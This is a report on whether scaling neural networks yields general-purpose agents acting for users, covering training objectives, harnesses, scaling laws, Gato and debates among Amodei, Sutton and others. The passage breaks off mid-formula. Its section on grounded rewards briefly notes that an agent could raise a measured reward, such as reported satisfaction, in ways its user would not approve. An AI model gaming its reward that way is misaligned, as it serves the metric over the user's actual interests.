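# Whether scaling learned models can yield general-purpose agents that act for users

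## What it means for a learned model to act for a user

An AI agent acts for a user by carrying out the user's instructions. If asked to book a doctor's appointment, for example, it opens the practice's website, picks a time, fills in the form and reports back. Companies now build these agents around one large neural network that learned from data, whereas earlier assistants relied heavily on rules that programmers wrote for each kind of job. Researchers disagree about whether making the same kind of model larger and training it longer is enough for it to see, listen, translate and carry out transactions for a person.

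There are four main positions in this dispute. One is that scale is enough, because larger models trained on more data will acquire whatever abilities are still missing. Another is that agents must learn from their own experience of acting. Some researchers want a different design for the network itself, and others hold that the software around the model matters as much as the model. These positions can overlap, since someone can believe in both learning from experience and better surrounding software.

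### From predicting words to taking actions

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters, often many billions of them. Training changes the parameters so that the network's output moves closer to a target. For a language model the target is simply the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Given "The clinic is closed on", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the real text continues with "Sunday" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.2. Its error on that word is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5 the error would have been 0.69, and at certainty zero. Over a text of N tokens, training tries to lower the average:

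L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for all the parameters and x_t for the token at position t. The training program uses calculus to find the slope of L with respect to each parameter, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers L. It repeats this on more text, over trillions of tokens in the largest runs.

A network that has to guess the word after "closed on" in many documents gets a lower error if its parameters capture something about opening hours. The network therefore learns a good deal from this training, even though the formula contains nothing about grammar, clinics or calendars. This first stage is called pre-training. Developers include images as well as text, which is how a model can take in a picture of a screen.

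A model fresh from pre-training continues documents. It does not particularly do what anyone asks, and the documents it learned from seldom record which button somebody clicked and what happened next. Developers usually add some training on worked examples of good behaviour, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. In the simplest version, each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to

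(R − b) · ∇ ln p_θ(actions taken)

where R is the reward for that attempt, b is the average reward over all attempts, and the last part is the direction that would make the same actions more probable. Say the model attempts a booking form ten times and three attempts end in a valid booking, worth a reward of 1 each. Then b is 0.3. The choices in the three good attempts get a push of +0.7 and the choices in the seven bad ones a push of −0.3. The method needs some way to check whether a booking is valid, which is easy on a practice website built for training and much harder for "find me a doctor I'll like". It also spreads one score over perhaps forty clicks, so a single attempt gives no hint as to which click was the mistake.

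The last ingredient is reasoning after training, when the model's parameters are fixed. Before it commits to an answer or a click, a model can produce intermediate text that works through what the screen shows and what to try next. This uses computing on every step, but it can make an agent faster overall by reducing the number of steps. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of jobs on a desktop computer, and changed only the setting for reasoning effort. Going from low to medium raised the average score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut the average time per task from 492 seconds to 268. The model generated more than twice as much text but needed 32.5 steps instead of 56, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that failed, such as trying to type spreadsheet text with key combinations. A newer model,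 Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 91.6% at both settings on the same tasks and took twice as long at the higher one.

### The loop, with a doctor's appointment as the example

In this report, an agent is a model run in a loop. It observes, chooses an action and receives the result, repeating these steps until the task ends. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, gives the model its tools, controls what is kept in its memory and carries out its actions.

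Take a user who types: book me a check-up at my usual practice, a morning next week, not Wednesday. The harness captures a screenshot of the browser and passes it to the model along with the request. The model's output is a short command, for instance a click at a point 1,410 pixels across and 212 down, where the page has an "Appointments" link. The harness moves the pointer and clicks. In typical systems, according to Aggarwal and colleagues, it takes two or three seconds from the command to the next screenshot, and that screenshot goes back to the model. Now there is a calendar. The model picks Tuesday at 9:40, and the next picture shows a form with boxes for name, date of birth and reason for the visit. It fills them in one at a time, presses the button at the bottom and gets a page with a reference number. At that point it should output a message to the user and stop. (The harness also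 stops the loop if the agent runs past a limit on steps or time.)

Written as a formula, the choice of action at step t is a draw from

p_θ(a_t | g, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

where g is the user's request, each o is a screenshot and each a is an action. It has the same shape as the formula for guessing the next word, with clicks and pictures in the place of text. That resemblance is a large part of why anyone thought a language model could do this.

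In each screenshot, the model has to tell a free slot from a greyed-out one and give coordinates accurate enough to click on the right day. It also has to allow for pages that have not finished changing. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster harness that returned screenshots within 2 to 28 milliseconds, which could be before the screen had responded. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" box that was missing from the first screenshot but present in the next, 5.8 seconds later, with no action in between. On a booking page, an agent that trusted the first screenshot might press the button twice.

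An agent booking an appointment has to understand language at several steps. It has to turn a request such as "a morning next week, not Wednesday" into a set of acceptable times, then complete a form that may ask about referrals or use a language the user does not read. If the practice takes bookings only by phone, the agent has to recognise speech, possibly over a bad line, and reply. It also has to read the last page carefully, because "We have received your request" does not mean the appointment is booked.

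An agent needs the user's authority as well as the skill to do a task. It may be able to tick a box on a form agreeing to a fee for missed appointments, for example, but it needs the user's permission to do so. A delegated transaction is a purchase, booking, application or negotiation that an agent carries out under a person's authority. Developers have mostly handled the question of permission by making the agent stop and ask. *Computer-Using Agent*, OpenAI's account of its first model of this kind, describes an agent that asks the user for confirmation before it enters login details or answers CAPTCHAs. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reports that the resulting product also asked before it placed an order or sent an email, and declined banking transactions altogether.

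Later agents can do more without confirmation from the user. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that asks a question and keeps working on whatever does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits on "consequential decisions". This is more convenient than constant confirmation, but it relies heavily on the model's judgement of which decisions are consequential. Booking a doctor's appointment at 9:40 instead of 9:20 probably isn't consequential, but booking with a different doctor might be.

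### What the harness keeps in view

The formula for choosing an action assumes that the model can use the whole history. In practice, a model can take into account only a limited amount of text and images at one time, called its context window. The history of a job that runs for hours may not fit, and the harness then has to select what to drop.

The usual remedy is to replace the older material with a summary, but each summary can lose something. If a summary omits "not Wednesday" and the other mornings fill up, the agent may book Wednesday even though it is otherwise working correctly. Alongside GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative for Codex, its harness for programming and office work. The model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows for details the notes left out. This feature changes what information the model can act on without changing the network.

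How much a model decides for itself seems to depend partly on the product around it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated how much Claude, the company's model, decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Among sessions using the same model class, Sonnet, those in Claude Code, a harness for long tasks, rated 0.26 points higher than those in the chat and office products. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in the chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. But people who open Claude Code may already intend to hand over the work, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the harness.

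### Two meanings of scaling, and one of "general-purpose"

Much of the disagreement over scaling comes from people using the word in two senses. In the narrow sense, scaling means using more parameters, data and compute with the same training recipe. In the broad sense, it means using more compute wherever it helps, including for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning when the model is used.

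The Gemini result shows the difference between the narrow and broad senses of scaling. The medium setting adds no parameters or training text to the low one, so the 24-point jump between them did not come from scaling in the narrow sense. It is a clear success for scaling in the broad sense, if that includes the computing spent on reasoning. Products are harder to classify. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (alignment is the effort to make a model follow its users' intentions), a list that both believers in narrow scaling and sceptics could cite. People who disagree about whether scaling has stalled may well be looking at the same results.

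A general-purpose agent should handle many unfamiliar tasks without engineering for each one. Using screenshots, mouse and keyboard helps, because the agent can then in principle operate any program a person can, without a special connection to it. Unfamiliar tasks are hard to identify, since a booking page that was absent from the training data may still resemble thousands that were in it. Developers also prepare their models for particular kinds of work. OpenAI, for example, mentions targeted training for professional environments, which include spreadsheets and presentations. Whether that counts as engineering for each task is partly subjective, but a workable test is whether somebody has to do new work before the agent can attempt a new task.

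### Assistants before and after the large models

The early assistants were not general-purpose by that test, although their builders wanted something close to it. In 2003 the US defence research agency DARPA began funding CALO, the "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". The research institute SRI International led several hundred researchers who tried to build an office assistant that would manage email, meetings and schedules and improve by watching its user. SRI spun off a company, Siri, in 2007. The company released an iPhone app in 2010 that could find a restaurant and reserve a table through partner services. Apple bought the company within months and built Siri into the iPhone in 2011. Siri could use only the services its engineers had connected. For each new kind of task, they had to describe the task, the words people use for it and the service that would carry it out.

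In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, which telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. Its voice included hesitations, and many listeners took it for human. Duplex relied largely on a neural network trained on phone conversations. Google said Duplex could converse naturally only in narrow domains for which the company had trained it intensively. Brian X. Chen and Cade Metz of The New York Times reported in 2019 that, according to Google, about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller, and a human stepped in on about 15% of the rest.

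The agents that followed were not limited to narrow domains. In October 2024, Anthropic let developers try a version of Claude that used screenshots, clicks and typing to operate whatever software was on the screen. OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* recounts that it could browse the web, fill in forms and place orders from a browser in the cloud. Operator was meant to be general but was unreliable, and OpenAI reported that its underlying model scored 38.1% on OSWorld. By July that year, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was advertising an agent that could plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. Developers were also turning to tools that let agents act. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked downloads of the add-on tools that connect agents to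 other software, and found that the share of tools for taking action, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 24% to 65% over 16 months.

Software work is still the main use of such agents in 2026, but other uses are growing. Using OpenAI's own records, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June, with the fastest growth among people who are not developers. These people use it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication. Users are also delegating longer jobs. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026, though a model estimated those hours from a small sample. Still, fewer than 1% of the individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex had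 used Codex in the preceding four weeks, compared with 17.3% of users with company accounts. There are now also personal agents for private life, such as OpenAI's Dots, launched in September. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, OpenAI suggests using them to watch for apartments, rearrange volunteers' shifts or start a refund request once the user approves. Shopping agents are still little used. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* that agents booked four Uber rides in the week of Halloween.

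## The view that scale is enough

Siri could book a table in 2010 because engineers had written down what booking a table involves. People who believe that scale is enough expect learned systems to outperform hand-built ones like this. They think researchers already have a general learning method that will do so once it has enough data and computing power.

The historical case comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. Under that assumption, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it works at first. A few years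 later, far more computing is available, and the program full of hand-written knowledge is often poorly suited to using it.

Sutton's best-known example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes with networks that learn from pictures.

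Sutton picked these four cases, and they don't show how long the long run is. The vision example also supports his argument less clearly than the others, since by his own account the winning networks kept some built-in ideas about images. More importantly, in the essay he recommends search and learning in general, and doesn't claim that predicting human text is the right way to learn. He wanted agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and he later criticised language models on related grounds.

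### The same curve in four fields

About 15 months before Sutton's essay, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which measured how much additional data improves a model's performance. They trained networks on slices of a dataset, roughly doubling the slice each time, and looked for the best model size for each slice. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time.

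In all four fields the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the error by the same fraction. The error is proportional to m^β, where m is the amount of data and β is a negative number that sets how steep the curve is. The exponents below come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Task | Error measured | β | Effect of doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
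|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a picture | wrong names | −0.309 | 19% lower | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% lower | 10 times as much |
| German-to-English translation | wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8% lower | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | average −ln p | −0.066 | 4% lower | 39,000 times as much |

The figures in the last column assume that the curve continues well past the sizes anyone had tested. Hestness and colleagues expected every real task to have a floor below which the error can't fall, although they hadn't reached one.

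For believers in scale, the attraction is that one recipe improved hearing, seeing and translating alike. The study also found that better network designs moved the whole curve down without making it steeper. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost identical exponents. If that holds generally, a clever design is worth a fixed multiple of data, and somebody with a plainer design can catch up by collecting more. (Hestness and colleagues were careful to say only that they had not yet found anything that changed the slope.)

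The curve had limits at both ends. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, the image networks did no better than guessing. This may matter for agents, because step-by-step records of people using software are much rarer than text. At the other end, small models stopped improving. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Past those points, more data helped only if the model grew too.

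### The formula, worked through

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the same kind of measurement on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Their models had up to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on up to 23 billion tokens. Doubling the parameters, with plenty of data, cut the prediction error by about 5%. Changing the network's shape had little effect if the total number of parameters stayed the same, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40.

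"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how best to use more computing power. For ten times the computing power, it recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

This turned out to be poor advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in computing. They attributed part of the disagreement to the schedule for training steps, which start large and shrink towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so when they measured the error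 partway through a run, the steps were still too large and the error was higher than a properly planned short run would have given. This distorted their comparison between training longer and building bigger models.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula for the error at the end of pre-training:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average error per token, measured as in the pre-training formula given earlier. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. For example, several days could follow "The clinic is closed on". The term A/N^a is the extra error from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra error from training on finite text. A and B set the size of those two terms, while a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published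 values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms come out as follows:

- model size: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 406.4 / 4,868 ≈ 0.083
- text: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 0.163
- total: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the size term falls to 0.038 and the text term to 0.086, which lowers the total error from 1.94 to 1.81. The computing needed is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much. It raises the typical probability given to the right token only from about 14% to about 16%, but it removes half of the avoidable error.

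The published numbers were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the trillions. On the corrected fit, scaling up in the example lowers the predicted error from 1.97 to 1.89. The corrected floor, E, is also higher, so before scaling up the model has only about 0.16 of avoidable error, against 0.25 on the original fit.

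The practical advice still holds after the correction. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example. Chinchilla had the same computing budget as Gopher, a much larger earlier model, and averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a later re-analysis, also found the guidance robust.

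Still, scaling laws are curves fitted to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between ranges of sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data at larger sizes and left it for later work.

### Gato, and "The Game is Over"

A scaling law for text doesn't establish that a bigger model could take actions such as pressing buttons. Two months after the Chinchilla results, another DeepMind team described Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*).

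"A Generalist Agent" converted all its training data into one kind of sequence. Text became word pieces, pictures became small square patches, and button presses and joint movements became numbered values. The paper then trained a single model, Gato, to predict the next item, much as one trains a language model. Most of the examples were recordings of specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on its own game or task. Gato learned to imitate them and received no reward of its own. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, it reached at least half the specialist's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero.

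Reed and colleagues compared three sizes of the network, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training. Nando de Freitas, a senior author, drew a broad conclusion from this in a Twitter reply to an opinion piece in The Next Web on 14 May 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" His list of what remained included making the models bigger, safer and faster, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI* quotes him as saying that solving those challenges "is what will deliver AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the approach, called the position "scaling-über-alles". But smarter memory and innovative data are research problems, so even de Freitas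 was proposing more than adding parameters.

Reed and colleagues tested Gato for transfer, meaning whether training on some tasks helped with others, by keeping four tasks out of the training data. Ideally they would have shown Gato a demonstration of each new task and let it continue from there, but its context window held only 1,024 tokens, too few for a useful demonstration. Instead, they gave the 364-million-parameter version some extra training on each new task and compared it with networks that had previously been trained on less data or none.

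Pretraining had mixed results. Pretraining on all the data worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task. Pretraining on text and images alone did not help with the pole task and made performance on the assembly task worse. It did help in a game of collecting apples in a 3D maze, perhaps because the maze looks a bit like a photograph, but pretraining on similar mazes was already enough. For Atari boxing, a network trained from scratch seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones.

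Gato did better on close variations of tasks it had trained on. Its training data included a robot stacking red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, whereas a network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Larger versions of Gato also needed fewer examples to adapt to new block shapes in simulation. Skills transferred between similar tasks, and size seemed to help, but there was little sign of transfer between tasks as different as captioning pictures and playing a boxing game.

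Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's size on Atari games alone, and it beat the average human at 44 games, against 23 for Gato. They took this as a hint that a bigger Gato would improve, since Gato had to fit hundreds of other tasks into the same number of parameters. That is plausible, but the result also means that learning the other tasks hadn't made Gato better at Atari overall.

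Text and images made up about 15% of Gato's training examples. In 2026, developers mostly build agents by starting with a model trained on huge amounts of text and images, then training it to act. This has worked well for computer tasks, judging by the rise in OSWorld scores since OpenAI's first computer-using model.

### How Amodei puts it now

Dario Amodei guided the project behind the 2020 scaling laws and now runs Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan also works. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he still stood by a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in it that clever new techniques don't matter very much and a few basic things do.

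Amodei recalled seven factors: the amount of computing, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two related to numerical stability during training. Pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL) each supply such an objective, and he said Anthropic now sees "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training".

This is scaling in the broad sense, since adding a stage of reinforcement learning to pre-training changes the training method. Amodei said that pre-training continues to bring gains, but he didn't suggest it would be enough alone. If any new training stage that uses more computing power counts as scaling, it becomes hard to say what would refute the hypothesis.

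The remaining claim is a testable prediction about transfer. Patel asked why companies pay for practice environments that teach a model to use Slack or a web browser if it is close to learning such things by itself. Amodei answered that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill, and he compared the situation to early language models. OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and didn't generalise well. GPT-2 was trained on a broad scrape of the web, and Amodei remembers that when he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, though not very well, without having been trained to do so. He expects practice at many kinds of task to have the same effect, and said that training on tasks with checkable answers already carries over substantially to tasks without them.

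His evidence for this is mostly internal to Anthropic, which has a large financial stake in the answer. He also grants that the models need far more text than any person reads, which he calls a puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He gives 90% odds that within ten years there will be "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that outdoes experts at most intellectual work. His main technical doubt concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

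### Does a lower error tell you what a model can do?

All the scaling laws above predict an average over tokens, but a user needs an agent to get a particular task right. Suppose one word in every 10,000 is the "not" in "not Wednesday", and a better model raises the probability it gives to the right reading from 0.1 to 0.9. The average error falls by ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002. Making Chinchilla ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text lowers the average error several hundred times as much. So a change that decides whether the user gets the right appointment may not be visible in the curve, and the average error can fall a lot without that change.

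Chinchilla had a lower prediction error than Gopher on every part of a large test collection of text, but it did not improve in every subject on the exam questions. It scored higher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four. One of the four was college mathematics, where Gopher scored 37% and Chinchilla 32%. Guessing would give 25%, since each question had four options. From these results, a reader in 2022 would not have expected mathematics to soon become AI's best subject.

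Believers can reply that they never promised a timetable for each ability. Kaplan and colleagues found that as models improved on the kind of text they were trained on, they improved on other kinds roughly in step, and 51 subjects out of 57 is a strong general trend. Amodei similarly told Patel that the overall pace has been about what he expected, though he doesn't know that he would have predicted "the specific direction of code".

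I think this reply is good enough to support the claim that larger models get better at most things. It doesn't show whether the next model will be able to rebook a cancelled appointment, which somebody has to test directly.

### Running short of text

The other objection is that good text is finite. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how many tokens a model of each size should train on. By the method that agrees with the 20-to-1 rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens and one with ten trillion needs 292 trillion. Some of the best sources were already running short in 2022. Chinchilla was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over because one pass supplied so little text.

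Developers also have a reason to train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model is cheaper to run, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, but it has to be trained on more text to make up for its size.

If D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens while N grows without limit, the size term in the formula disappears but the text term remains, and the error approaches 1.85 on the original fit or 1.89 on the corrected one. Increasing both the parameters and the text tenfold gives 1.81 or just under 1.89. By this formula, an infinitely large model trained on the same text would therefore do no better than a model ten times larger trained on ten times the text. The formula assumes that training uses each piece of text only once. Some repetition probably helps, so this comparison somewhat overstates the problem of limited text.

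Developers have several ways around a shortage of training text. They can use better text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and others (2024), which found that it is better to use fewer tokens per parameter when the data is of higher quality. Developers can also let the model look things up in a large library during training, which Hoffmann and colleagues say can raise the effective number of tokens about tenfold, or they can add pictures, sound and video. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples, such as attempts to fill in a booking form.

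The last of these replies seems the most important for agents because it supplies the records of actions that the web lacks. But it needs a score for each attempt, and many errands have no clear way to be scored. Anyone who answers the text shortage with reinforcement learning, or with a library the model can search, has also given up the claim that the same recipe on a larger scale is enough. I don't see a good answer to the shortage that keeps to that narrow claim, unless there is much more usable text than people think.

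### How the forecasts turned out

Sceptics have often predicted that AI progress was about to slow down. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

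Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind, the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also forecast that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. They had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

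Other forecasts were also too conservative, but by less. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models would be 80% reliable on software tasks that take a person three hours, but models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the figure was already $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly fast, has been among the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

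Todd's scorecard is evidence against the claim that the methods of early 2025 were close to exhausted, but it is weaker evidence that scale alone is enough. Todd originally argued that four things would keep working together: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more computing at the time of use, and the software around the model. Only pre-training is scaling in the narrow sense, and the software isn't scaling in either the narrow or the broad sense. The scorecard doesn't show how much each of the four contributed. It also relies heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and contains no forecast about agents that shop or make appointments.

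Todd does report one prediction that most people got right, which was that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

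## The view that agents must learn from their own experience

One possible reason for AI's small effect on employment is that agents don't get better at a job by doing it. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, made this argument in June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours on small tools to help produce his show. He rated language models 5 out of 10 at tidying transcripts, choosing clips and helping write essays. Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, quotes his complaint that "there's no way to give a model high level feedback". A human editor would get such feedback in the first week and do better in the second.

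Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means that a model keeps improving from experience after deployment without losing older skills. Some see its absence as a defect that developers can fix. Believers in scale often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but he thinks the problem comes from training on human text in the first place.

### Why Sutton doubts imitation

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models learn what a person did in a given situation, whereas an intelligent system has to find out what works. In pre-training, a model only predicts the next token, and its prediction doesn't affect which token comes next, so Sutton doesn't count this as having a goal. He argues that without a goal, no answer is better than any other, and ordinary use can't reveal that the model has made a mistake.

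He also argues that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel objected that a model will answer if you ask it how a user is likely to reply. Sutton granted this, but said that if the user replies differently, the model "will not change because an unexpected thing has happened". For example, if somebody else takes a slot while a booking agent is filling in the form, the agent can read the error message and choose another slot. But unless something has stored the lesson, it will fill in the form just as slowly on the same website next month.

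Patel's better objection was that developers had already used reinforcement learning to give language models the goal of solving hard mathematics problems, and it had worked. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a program can compute what follows from each step, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. The biggest surprises in Todd's scorecard have since come from mathematics and programming, which fits this distinction. But Sutton also concedes a lot with this reply, because a practice website that checks whether a booking is valid gives a language model a goal outside mathematics too. Sutton's argument therefore applies much better to pre-training alone than to the agents of 2026, which developers also train by reinforcement learning.

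Sutton said that researchers could in principle start with the human knowledge in a language model and add learning from experience later. In practice, he thinks, they get attached to the human knowledge and lose to people with more scalable methods, though he admitted he was speculating about why. By 2026 he sounded more conciliatory. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about the two men's company, Oak Lab, he said that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed, his former student, had no objection to any amount of pre-training. They both objected that the model stops learning when people start using it.

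Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, favors starting with text for a practical reason: he once tried to build an agent without it. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025) that he had worked at OpenAI on an early agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never completes anything, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Today's computer-using agents get past this stage because they begin as language models. Karpathy also doubts that animals learn from scratch, as Sutton's view implies. A zebra runs within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built in a great deal, and he regards pre-training as a crude substitute for evolution.

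Patel pointed out a weakness in that comparison. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to supply mainly a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pre-training supplies both, and that the knowledge may hold agents back because they rely on it too much when they meet something unlike what is on the internet.

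David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, is now trying the approach that Karpathy thinks was tried too early. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains agents by reinforcement learning without pre-training or human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a glowing account by Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company. If such an agent learned to run errands on ordinary websites, that would be strong evidence against Karpathy's view.

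### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the fullest positive case for learning from experience in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They point out that good text is in short supply and that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs based on human work, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

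Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent trained to imitate human reasoning might have explained a physical problem by spirits 5,000 years ago and by Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People moved on from each way of thinking by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think an agent will have to do the same. This is a good argument about scientific discovery, but it applies less clearly to tasks like booking a doctor's appointment, where the agent mostly needs to know things that somebody already knows.

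The essay's discussion of rewards is its most relevant part for personal agents. Developers often ask an expert to judge an agent's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. Human opinion still counts if it concerns the result, as when someone reports how a cake tasted rather than whether the recipe looks good. For a booking agent, a grounded reward might depend on whether the user kept the appointment, which is better evidence of success than a transcript that reads well.

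A personal agent also has to pursue whatever its user wants. Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that computes a reward from the user's request and the available measurements. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would then adjust how it combines them. Their sketch leaves a hard problem open, because an agent can raise a measured quantity, including reported satisfaction, in ways the user wouldn't approve of. The Interconnects post raises a related worry about this kind of training when the user is part of the environment the agent learns from.

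Real rewards may also arrive late. The simple reinforcement-learning formula given earlier spreads one score over perhaps forty clicks. Sutton's remedy, temporal difference learning, adds a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the outcome is known. Let V(s) be the estimated chance of success from situation s, and r the reward received at that step, if any. Each action then gets the score

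δ = r + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

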